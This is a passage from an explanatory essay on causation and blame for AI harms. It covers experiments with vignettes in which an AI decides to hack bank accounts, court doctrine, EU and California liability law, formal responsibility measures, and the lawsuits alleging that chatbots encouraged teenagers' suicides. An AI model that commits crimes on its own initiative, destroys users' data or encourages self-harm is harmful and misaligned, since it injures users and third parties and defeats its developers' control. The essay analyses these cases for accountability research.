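| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI asks for money, user chooses to hack | 27.4 | 92.7 |

When the human and the AI both took part in a planned crime, participants rated the human higher whichever role he had. When only the hacker chose the crime, they rated the hacker higher, whether the hacker was the human or the AI. But in every role, they rated the human higher than the AI in the same role.

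None of the formal tests so far would produce that last difference. Swapping the names does not change the equations, so the but-for, Halpern–Pearl and NESS tests must return the same result for the AI and the human in the same role. A normality ranking could distinguish them, but only if we assume that people regard a human's crime as less normal than an AI's. Autonomy is a more natural explanation, but Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much of it participants attributed to either party. Some of the difference may also arise because the swapped stories are stranger than the originals, since the AI wants money for its own political campaign.

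### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

A fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the low-agency story, the developer released the system to beat its competitors, even though tests had shown that the system could plan attacks on banks. In the medium-agency story, the developer had not tested the system properly. The developer's causal ratings in the two stories (77.9 and 81.8) did not differ significantly, so participants seemed to judge ignoring a known danger and failing to look for one as about equally causal. The developer's rating was close to the malicious user's in the first story (85.7) and to the AI's in the second (73.3).

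Participants' answers about what would have happened otherwise fit these causal ratings poorly. In the low-agency story, they put the chance of the losses at 58.8% without the user and 23.8% without the AI, yet they gave the user a causal rating of 85.7 and the AI only 54.3. If people rated causes simply by asking what would have happened without them, they would have rated the AI higher. Perhaps participants thought that another criminal would have used the same system in the user's place, but still considered the user the stronger cause.

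Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer reduces the causal responsibility people assign to the user, but not to the AI. At the medium level, the rating for the user, Brown, fell from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1 in the fourth. But the stories in the second study also described Brown's political ambitions, which the fourth study left out. The first study is a closer comparison because its stories left out both the ambitions and the developer. Brown's rating there was 42.2, so the fall is 4.1 points instead of 12.8.

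The fifth study divided the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an agentic tool, which carried them out. When the AI had chosen to hack, the tool received a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user 25.0. The part that acted last received the higher rating, as the person who acts last does when two people are involved. When the user had ordered the crime, the ratings of the two parts did not differ significantly, and the user received 88.7.

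Here the user's rating is well below the 42.2 in the first study and the 50.9 in the second, so describing the AI in more detail seems to have made the user look less important. Participants rated each party separately rather than dividing a fixed total among them. An investigator who describes an AI system component by component may therefore make the person who used it seem less important, even though the facts about that person are the same.

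### Why studies of machines disagree

Earlier comparisons between people and machines gave mixed results. According to Carro and Lagnado, people in two driving studies blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found similar judgments of humans and AI systems in health care. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. This result fits the role swap, where the AI also received lower ratings for the same part.

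These studies made different kinds of comparison. Comparing a driver with the car's software involves two parties with different roles in one event, while Stuart and Kneer held the decision fixed and changed who made it. The two methods gave opposite results in the medium-agency bank story, where participants rated the AI higher than the user but lower than a human who made the same choice. Joo (2024) found that people blamed an AI more, and held the human less accountable, when they attributed more of a mind to the AI.

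Experiments with short stories are good at showing that a particular change in the facts alters people's average judgment, but less good at showing how large the effect would be elsewhere. Researchers can assign versions of a story at random and keep everything else the same. However, all of Carro and Lagnado's studies concern one kind of crime, and all the participants came from the United Kingdom or the United States. They gave their ratings after a few minutes with a story, and their answers had no consequences.

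A first reaction may also differ from a considered judgment. Each participant in the role-swap comparison read only the original story or only the swapped one, so we do not know whether people who read both together would still rate the human higher, or whether the difference would shrink as it did for the green cap.

The stories also present as fact details that would be disputed after a real incident. In the medium-agency version, participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. Real investigators would have logs, a vague instruction and several competing explanations of why the system acted. The ratings show how people respond when they are told that the AI made the choice, which the user and the developer would often contest.

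## Causation in law and in claims over AI harm

When a user and a developer each deny having chosen a harmful act, a court may have to decide between them. It considers causation in two stages. The first is cause in fact, or whether the defendant's conduct brought about the harm. The second is legal or proximate cause, which limits how far liability extends. The US Supreme Court cites Hart and Honoré for this division in *Burrage v. United States* (2014).

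A defendant cannot avoid the first stage just by pointing out that the harm had several causes. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* describes an insurer that refused to admit that its drunken client had caused a collision by driving through a stop sign. The insurer argued that the cause might have been her drinking, her speed or her inattention, and that nobody really knew. The appeal court replied that these "epistemological doubts" showed philosophical sophistication but little respect for the rules of procedure.

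The second stage is necessary because the but-for test counts too many things as causes. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court gives the example of a cargo lost when a ship sinks in a storm. The loss would not have happened without the storm, but it also would not have happened if nobody had built the ship or bought the cargo. The judges regard these false positives as the test's main weakness and think it rarely misses a real cause.

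Courts limit which causes count partly by asking what was foreseeable. In *Burrage*, the defence wanted the jury to decide whether the death was either a direct result or a reasonably probable consequence of the drug. A later person's free choice can also end the first person's liability. This traditional doctrine, *novus actus interveniens* ("a new intervening act"), applies only if the later person is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing, and free from pressure. If a student from a locksmith's class later burgles a house, the student's choice "breaks the chain" of causation, even if the burglary depended on the class.

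In the causal model, the burglary still depends on the class. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, therefore uses the term "scope of liability" instead of "proximate cause" to keep this limit separate from the factual question of causation.

### When but-for is required

Joshua Banka died in 2010 after taking several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years for the seller if death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received a 20-year sentence.

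The Supreme Court reversed this part of the conviction, holding that "results from" requires a but-for cause, at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself. The Court compared two baseball games in which the first batter hits a home run. Everyone would agree that a 1–0 win resulted from the home run, but nobody would say that of a 5–2 win, even though the home run added to the score.

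The prosecution had proposed a looser test, under which the heroin would count as a cause if it contributed to a combination of drugs that was a but-for cause. A well-known legal textbook offered a similar rule for cases with several actors. If their combined conduct was a but-for cause but no individual's conduct was, each individual's conduct counts as a cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl version gives a similar result for the two reviewers in running case 2, whose approvals are each part of a joint cause. But the textbook rule would also make agent B a cause of the lost folder in running case 1, because A and B together meet the but-for test, although neither does alone. The Supreme Court noted that no judicial opinion had approved the textbook rule by 1984, and declined to adopt the prosecution's version.

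One reason was the statute's wording, together with the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Another was that nobody could specify how large a contribution had to be. One expert had testified that Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. The court wrote "Who knows" about whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%.

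Burrage won on this point because the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Banka would have lived, and it admitted that it had no such evidence. The court did not find that Banka would have died anyway. The formal definitions assume the equations are known, so they don't need a burden of proof. In court, the relevant equation is often unknown, and the uncertainty counts against whoever has to prove the point.

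Burrage was still guilty of selling the heroin, which carried its own sentence. Weinstein (2019) argues that the decision led to little, if any, change in the scope of the longer sentence, and reports that the number of people sentenced under the provision nearly tripled after 2013.

### When either cause was enough

*Burrage* left open what happens when each cause would have been sufficient alone. In the judgment's example, one attacker stabs a victim while another, acting independently, shoots him, and both wounds are fatal. Courts generally hold the attacker with the knife liable for the killing, even though the victim would have died from the shot alone.

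For civil claims, section 26 of the Restatement adopts the but-for test, and section 27 adds an exception. If each of several acts would have caused the physical harm "at the same time" without the others, all of them count as factual causes. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), this exception follows *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota decision about two merging fires like those used to illustrate the NESS test.

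If the faulty change in running case 2 injured someone, both reviewers would come under section 27, because each approval alone would have merged the change at the same time. The words "at the same time" matter in running case 1 if we suppose that the lost folder led to a physical injury. Agent B's job alone would have deleted the folder at 12:05 instead of 12:00. If those five minutes affected when the injury happened, section 27 does not apply, and Agent A's job must pass the ordinary but-for test. Whether it passes depends on how precisely we describe the harm, which is the difficulty Lewis had with late preemption.

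Earlier Restatements also allowed a vaguer test, under which conduct counted as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The third Restatement dropped this test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the change persuaded the highest court in Massachusetts to prefer the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Where courts follow this approach, overdetermination is a narrow exception to the but-for test.

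### When no single cause was necessary or sufficient

In March 2020 the British government restricted businesses across the country because of Covid-19. Many businesses had insurance against losses caused by cases of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions even if one such area had been free of Covid, so local cases made no difference. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, brought a test case for the policyholders.

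The UK Supreme Court accepted that the government would probably have acted the same way, but rejected the insurers' conclusion. About 20 circles with a 25-mile radius would cover almost all of England, and the insurers could make the same argument against the policyholders in each one. If it succeeded everywhere, the restrictions would have had no insured cause, even though the government imposed them in response to all the cases in the country.

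The judges discuss an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff. Suppose that 14 would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the loss. The formal definitions avoid that conclusion. Under the NESS test, each push is a cause because it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of 14. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl version, any seven pushes form a joint cause, since without them only 13 people would have been pushing, so each push is part of a cause.

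The court held that each case of Covid-19 that had occurred by the date of a government measure was a separate and equally effective cause of that measure. A policyholder needed to show only that at least one of those cases was within the area the policy covered.

One insurer proposed comparing the combined effect of the cases inside the circle with that of all the cases outside it. The judges found this unworkable because the policies set no threshold, whether 40%, 30% or some other share. They also thought it unreasonable for uninsured cases elsewhere to cancel cover for insured ones nearby.

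Two of the judges in *Arch* had earlier sided with an insurer on a similar question. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the case, the earlier dispute was over a New Orleans hotel damaged by a hurricane. The insurer argued successfully that damage to the city would have kept guests away even if the hotel had been untouched. George Leggatt was one of the arbitrators, and Nicholas Hamblen heard the appeal. In 2021 they wrote the main judgment in *Arch*, which overruled the earlier decision.

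The judges also rejected part of Richard Wright's view of causation. Wright argued that a teaspoon of water added to a flood does contribute to the destruction, and that our reluctance to call it a cause is a judgment about responsibility. The judges denied that causation is purely a question of fact in this sense. In their view, whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause depends on why we are asking. In an insurance claim, fault is irrelevant and the question is which risks the insurer agreed to cover.

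*Burrage* and *Arch* fit this view. In both, one side argued that contributing to a combined effect was enough for causation. The court in *Burrage* rejected the argument, which would have added years to a prison sentence under an ambiguous statute, while the court in *Arch* accepted it to decide who would bear a commercial loss under a contract. A formal definition that gives one verdict for each causal structure cannot reproduce this difference unless it also takes the purpose of the question as an input.

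### Proving that an AI system caused harm

An AI product may contain one company's model, another's software and a third's modifications, and it may keep changing after it is sold. An injured person may not know which part failed or have access to the records that would show it. Even with the records, it may be hard to explain why a model produced a particular output.

Courts have dealt with similar uncertainty in claims over toxic substances. A tentative draft of the Restatement calls actual causation "specific causation", to distinguish it from general causation. Group studies can show general causation, meaning that a substance causes a disease, but not that it caused a particular plaintiff's disease. Even so, courts have generally let a jury consider the claim if the disease is more than twice as common among exposed people as among unexposed people.

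The civil standard of proof requires a claim to be more likely true than not. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 unexposed people fall ill, compared with 25 in 10,000 exposed people. If exposure only adds cases, 15 of the 25 would not have occurred without it, so there is a 60% chance that a given exposed patient's illness is one of them. At exactly double the unexposed rate, the chance would be 50%, which is not enough. This calculation treats all exposed people alike, so evidence about the individual can change the answer.

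The draft also has a rule for cases where the plaintiff cannot identify which defendant caused the harm. Suppose that two companies each negligently gave an AI agent permission to edit a patient's prescription. One agent changed the dose and injured the patient, but neither company kept a log. Ordinarily the patient would lose against both companies, because the patient could not prove that either one caused the injury. But if the patient sues both and proves that at least one of them caused it, section 28 shifts the burden of proof, and each company must show that it was not the cause.

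The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, without proof of fault. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date.

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, and in some situations the court must presume the missing step:

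| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| The causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| The defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what the court is to presume is likely |

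The last row matters most for AI. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the directive, the European Union uses the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant doesn't have to explain what makes the system difficult to understand. The safety-rule presumption also covers products that lack legally required logging, so a manufacturer cannot benefit from a lack of records.

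The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a defective home assistant sometimes deletes files without permission, and a family's photographs disappear. The loss is typical of the defect, so the court presumes the causal link, but the manufacturer can rebut the presumption with a log showing that another program deleted the photographs first. The directive does not cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes, so a company that lost a shared work folder, as in running case 1, would need another legal basis for its claim.

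The outcome is less clear if the assistant deleted the photographs at 12:00 and another program would have deleted them at 12:05. The directive does not define "causal link". Its presumptions help a claimant prove one without specifying what it consists of, so national courts will still need a test for preemption.

The directive also settles some questions of responsibility as a matter of policy. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if a hacker deliberately exploited a weakness in the product. Under the traditional doctrine, the hacker's free choice might have broken the chain of causation. The recitals justify the rule by the need to protect consumers, which is a reason to make the manufacturer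 pay but has no bearing on what caused the damage.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* rules out one argument about intervening acts. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that the system autonomously caused the harm. Developers and users might otherwise hope that a court would treat the AI's decision as the real cause. In Carro and Lagnado's first bank study, people gave the AI that decided to hack the accounts a much higher causal rating than the user.

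The state legislature added this section through the bill AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

The ban is narrow. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, may also point to other people's fault. The bank's customers would therefore still have to prove their case against the user or the developer. A developer could not argue that the AI is to blame because it chose the crime, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. These arguments rely on much the same facts, and courts will have to distinguish between them. The foreseeability argument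 would be weak if the AI system had a record of similar behaviour.

### The chatbot suicide cases

Claims that a chatbot contributed to a suicide raise questions at both stages. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an emotional dependence that led to his death. The company's motion to dismiss relied mainly on free speech, and in May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so the lawsuit produced no verdict on causation.

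In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They attribute this to OpenAI's design of the product. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

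His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to cause in fact, because they suggest that he might have died anyway. The breach of the terms is relevant to proximate cause, since OpenAI says it could not have foreseen such use, and to his own share of the fault. AB 316 would still allow both arguments, because neither relies on the claim that the chatbot acted autonomously.

Under the traditional doctrine, a person's decision to end their life is a free act that breaks the chain of causation only if the person is old enough to be responsible, of sound mind and free from pressure. The plaintiffs can argue that a child in a mental health crisis meets none of these conditions, especially if the chatbot was a source of the pressure.

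The record of the conversations gives these plaintiffs one advantage over people who sue over toxic substances. It can show what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied. But it cannot directly show what the user would have done if the chatbot had replied differently, and a study of other users would be weak evidence about one teenager.

Many similar claims are now in the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued the company in one week in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes bereaved families finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

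In these cases, it will matter what the chatbot's behaviour is compared with. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a claim in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, a design can be a cause if *some* alternative would have prevented the outcome, which could include a chatbot that calls the police whenever a user sounds sad, though nobody has a duty to build one. A negligence claim requires a narrower comparison, with what would have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. If its duty was to keep children off the service, the court must imagine the teenager without the chatbot, but if its duty was to end dangerous conversations, the court must imagine a chatbot that stopped replying and gave a helpline number. The harm might depend on the company's conduct under only one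 of these comparisons, so the court has to decide what the duty was before it can apply the but-for test.

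## From cause to degree of responsibility and blame

When several companies are liable under the EU directive, a list of causes doesn't help them much, because every company on it counts equally. To divide the cost, or to decide which agent in a team most needs correcting, we need a number for each party's degree of responsibility.

### Counting the other changes needed

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

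For Mr. B's voters, k is 5 when he wins 11–0 and 0 when he wins 6–5, which gives the degrees of 1/6 and 1 mentioned earlier. If he wins 8–3, k is 2 and each of his voters has degree 1/3. The voters' degrees don't add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election.

In running case 2, the merge would depend on the first reviewer's approval if the second reviewer had rejected the change. That alters one fact of the case, so each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

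Running case 1 is less straightforward, because A's degree of responsibility depends on which scenarios we allow. If we hold DB at its actual value of 0, the loss depends on agent A. This changes no variable from its actual value, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. But this result relies on a strange scenario in which B's job finds the folder and leaves it alone. Chockler and Halpern discuss the equivalent scenario for Suzy and Billy and allow that we may want to exclude it. If we do, we have to suppose that B's job never ran, which is one change, so A's degree falls to 1/2.

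*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a version of degree of responsibility that fits the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The degree is 1/k, where k is the number of events in the joint cause plus the number of variables held fixed. The reviewers still get 1/2 each, because their joint cause contains two events. Agent A also gets 1/2, for one event and one variable held fixed. An agent that destroyed the folder by itself therefore gets the same degree as one of two agents that made the same mistake together.

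The measure is more useful for deciding what to repair than for guiding how agents should act. Alechina and colleagues apply it to plans that need several agents, such as a highway upgrade in which one agent lays cables and another surfaces the road. If one necessary task is left undone, the agent that skipped it has a degree of responsibility of 1. If n necessary tasks are left undone, each agent that skipped one has a degree of 1/n. The lower number is useful to an engineer because correcting only one of several failures would not have saved the plan. But an agent's responsibility for skipping a task also falls when other agents skip theirs.

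Chockler and Halpern suggest that degree of responsibility can also measure fault tolerance. If no component has a degree of responsibility above 1/3 for keeping a system running, the system can survive any two failures at once.

### What the agent believed

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know exactly what happened and how the parts of the case affect one another. The agent usually knew less. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting:

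Degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws her rock.

| Situation | Probability | Suzy's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The bottle is already broken | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both rocks will hit together | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Her rock will hit first | 1/4 | 1 |
| Billy will not throw | 1/4 | 1 |

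Her degree of blame is 5/8, whatever happens next. Blame and responsibility can differ completely. For example, a marksman who fires the only live bullet but was certain his rifle held blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0.

We also have to decide which beliefs to use when calculating the degree of blame. A doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but high given what he would have believed if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. A lawyer for the family would argue for using the second set of beliefs, but the formula doesn't specify which set to use.

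Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure something different: how far the agent could have lowered the chance of the outcome. Let P(φ | a) be the probability of the outcome φ if the agent does a, and let c(a) be the cost of doing it. The blameworthiness of a compared with an alternative a′ is:

max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

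The first factor is the avoidable risk. The second factor reduces the score if the alternative would have cost the agent more. N is a number larger than any cost, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest score for any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, the avoidable risk is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

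Suppose that in running case 2 the first reviewer knows that the change is faulty and thinks there is a 60% chance that the second reviewer will reject it. If the second reviewer rejects it, the first reviewer's approval is decisive, so the first reviewer has responsibility 1. If the second reviewer approves it, each has responsibility 1/2. The first reviewer's degree of blame is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8. Approving the change instead of rejecting it raises the chance of a merge from 40% to 100%, so the first reviewer's blameworthiness is 0.6. If rejecting the change costs 2 units more than approving it and N is 10, blameworthiness falls to 0.48.

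Now suppose the first reviewer is certain that the second will approve. The first reviewer's degree of blame is 1/2, but their blameworthiness is 0, because rejecting the change would not have affected the chance of a merge.

An agent can be blameworthy even if its act caused nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness, causation and intention as ingredients of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act been unable to affect that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted it even if Sibella had been safe, so he did not intend her death, but he can still be blameworthy for it.

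### Agents who are certain the harm will happen anyway

Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each was certain that the other would shoot, so neither could have expected to change the outcome. If blame requires that expectation, neither is blameworthy. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) considers it unacceptable for nobody to be responsible in such a case.

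Beckers proposes a yes-or-no definition with two conditions. The causal condition is that the agent's act was a CNESS cause of the outcome, which means that it was a NESS cause and made a difference to how the outcome came about. The epistemic condition concerns what the agent believed. It holds if the agent had an alternative that, by its own beliefs, would have had one of these effects:

- It would have made the outcome less likely.
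- It would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

Both assassins are responsible because each could have avoided killing the victim by holding fire, even though the victim would have been just as certain to die. The same is true of two reviewers who each approve a faulty change, certain that the other will too.

Beckers takes the idea of minimising one's own causal role from Braham and van Hees, who use it as the whole epistemic condition. He gives it second place because it gives the wrong result in one case. Two assassins each control one of a bomb's two switches. If the second assassin turns his switch on, the bomb is certain to explode. If he leaves it off, the bomb explodes only if the first assassin turns hers on, which he thinks is 60% likely. If she does, leaving his switch off would help activate a detonator because of the wiring, so his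 inaction would count as a cause. Turning his switch on reduces his chance of causing the explosion from 60% to 40%, but raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. He is plainly responsible if he turns it on and causes the explosion, even though he minimised his chance of causing it.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It adds the avoidable increase in the chance of the outcome to α times the avoidable increase in the chance of causing it, ignoring the second term if it is negative. Beckers gives no value for α and leaves the choice to the assessor. For the reviewer who thought the other was 60% likely to reject, the result is 0.6 + α. For the one who was certain the other would approve, it is α. With a small α, that reviewer would have almost as little responsibility as under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's choice.

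The degree of responsibility fits one finding about people's judgments. Suppose one assassin always shoots, another almost never does, and this time both shoot. The reliable assassin has the higher degree because they could expect to be decisive, while the unreliable one could expect the victim to die anyway. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people likewise held the agent who acted typically more responsible when either act was enough to cause the outcome.

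### Dividing blame within a group

A different response is to assess the group first. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each one's blameworthiness is close to 0, because he expected the fish to die whatever he did. But the group as a whole is clearly to blame if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit.

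Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare the chance of the outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated, and lower the group's blameworthiness according to how difficult coordinating would have been. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is very difficult and even the group has little blameworthiness. If they could easily have set up a system of fines, the group's blameworthiness is high.

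To divide the group's blame among its members, they impose three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's total, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and an agent that contributes at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one case as in another must get at least as large a share. Only one method satisfies all three. This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. If v(S) is the blameworthiness of a group S and there are n agents, agent j's share is:

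Σ over groups S containing j of [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

The formula gives the average increase in a group's blameworthiness when agent j joins, taken over every possible order of adding the agents one at a time.

To see how this works with three agents, we can add to running case 2 the coding agent that wrote the fault. The merge goes wrong only if the coding agent writes the fault and at least one reviewer approves it. Suppose that any group could have coordinated at no cost. The coding agent could have prevented the fault alone, and so could the two reviewers together, but neither reviewer could have done so alone. The six orders give the following results:

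| Order of joining | Agent that makes the group able to prevent the fault |
|---|---|
| Coder, reviewer 1, reviewer 2 | Coder |
| Coder, reviewer 2, reviewer 1 | Coder |
| Reviewer 1, coder, reviewer 2 | Coder |
| Reviewer 2, coder, reviewer 1 | Coder |
| Reviewer 1, reviewer 2, coder | Reviewer 2 |
| Reviewer 2, reviewer 1, coder | Reviewer 1 |

The coding agent's share is 4/6 and each reviewer's is 1/6.

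Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with methods that have no fixed total. One is the marginal contribution, which is how much the agent could have improved the result alone while the others acted as they did. Another is the Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every subgroup equal weight. For the three agents, the methods give these scores:

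| Method | Coder | Each reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

A fixed total suits a bill split among several companies, but it makes each agent's share depend on how many others were involved. If a third reviewer had also approved the fault, the reviewers could have stopped it only by all three acting together. The coding agent's share would then rise from 2/3 to 3/4, even though its conduct would be the same. Its degree of responsibility would stay at 1, while each reviewer's would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

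The Shapley value can also penalise an agent for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this for agents that act over many steps, but an example with one choice shows how it happens. Suppose two agents score 10 points if both follow a plan, but the second agent ignores it. The first can still follow the plan, which scores 0, or switch to a fallback, which scores 2 whatever the second agent does.

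If the first agent follows the plan, it could have gained 2 points by switching to the fallback, given what the second agent did. If the second agent had also followed the plan, the first would have had nothing to correct. The average of 2 and 0 is 1, which is the first agent's Shapley share of the 10 lost points. If the first agent switches to the fallback, it could have gained nothing by acting differently, given what the second agent did, but switching would have lost the team 8 points if the second agent had followed the plan. Its Shapley share is then the average of 0 and 8, or 4 of the 8 lost points. Switching therefore reduces the team's loss by 2 points but raises the first agent's blame from 1 to 4. Under the marginal contribution, switching would lower its blame from 2 to 0, so a designer who uses blame to penalize agents has a reason to prefer that measure.

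In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) make the related complaint that the Shapley value tends to give more blame to agents that contribute more to the task. The philosopher D. E. Cooper denied in 1968 that a group's responsibility can always be divided. He compared it to a good stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a definite amount in each. On that view, it is a mistake to require that the shares add up to the total.

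Friedenberg and Halpern's example shows that the shares also depend on whose beliefs we use. A committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone wants to pass, with five members voting no. Members could have pressed one another to vote yes, at some cost. Under the beliefs of one member who voted no, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. Another no voter has the same beliefs but could have changed her own vote at a lower cost, so her score is 0.120. A third no voter thought that pressure would be less effective, which lowers the group's score to 0.317 but raises hers to 0.079, because her own vote then mattered more. A member who voted yes still has a score of 0.022, since she could have tried to persuade the others. These scores come from different sets of beliefs and costs, so they are not shares of one total.

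### When nobody scores above zero

A responsibility gap arises when an outcome is bad but no agent's score is above zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure produces a gap when two reviewers are each certain of the other's approval. The marginal contribution produces one regardless of what the reviewers believed, because neither could have prevented the merge alone.

*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) proposes an account, meant for climate policy, that tries to avoid such gaps. The account generally does not let an agent rely on what others will probably do, because every member of a firing squad could then escape responsibility by pointing to the rest. It measures how much the act worsened the best result still available in each scenario the agent could not rule out. The largest such loss is the risk the agent took, and the agent's responsibility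 is the sum of the risks in all its choices. On this measure, each reviewer took a risk of 1 by approving the change, because the other might have rejected it.

This closes the gap, but it also separates responsibility from actual causation. An agent who fires an unloaded gun at someone, not knowing whether it is loaded, gets a score of 1 for a death that did not occur. An agent who hesitates before rescuing a drowning stranger but still arrives in time gets a score equal to the chance that the delay would have been fatal.

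A harder problem appears in Hiller and Heitzig's example of cooling and heating. Humanity does not know whether an ice age is coming and cannot assign a probability to it. Greenhouse gas emissions are the only way to prevent disaster if an ice age is coming, but they will cause a disaster if it is not. Emitting and not emitting each lead to certain disaster in one of the two cases, so each carries a risk of 1, and humanity counts as fully responsible whatever it does, even if all goes well. Hiller and Heitzig therefore consider another measure, which counts only risk above the lowest available. Both options then score 0, so humanity does not count as responsible even if its choice leads to disaster.

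| Measure | Emit | Do not emit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taken | 1 | 1 | Responsibility is unavoidable |
| Risk above the minimum | 0 | 0 | Nobody is responsible for a disaster |

They see no reasonable measure that avoids both problems, and conclude that we have to choose between them. This is a judgment about one kind of case rather than a general proof, and it assumes that the probabilities are unknown. If an ice age were known to be only 10% likely, emitting would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 90%, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would give emitting a blameworthiness of 0.8 before any allowance for cost. The dilemma remains for an agent that cannot tell how likely each outcome is, such as one that receives an ambiguous alarm in a factory where a needless shutdown and a missed warning would both be disastrous.

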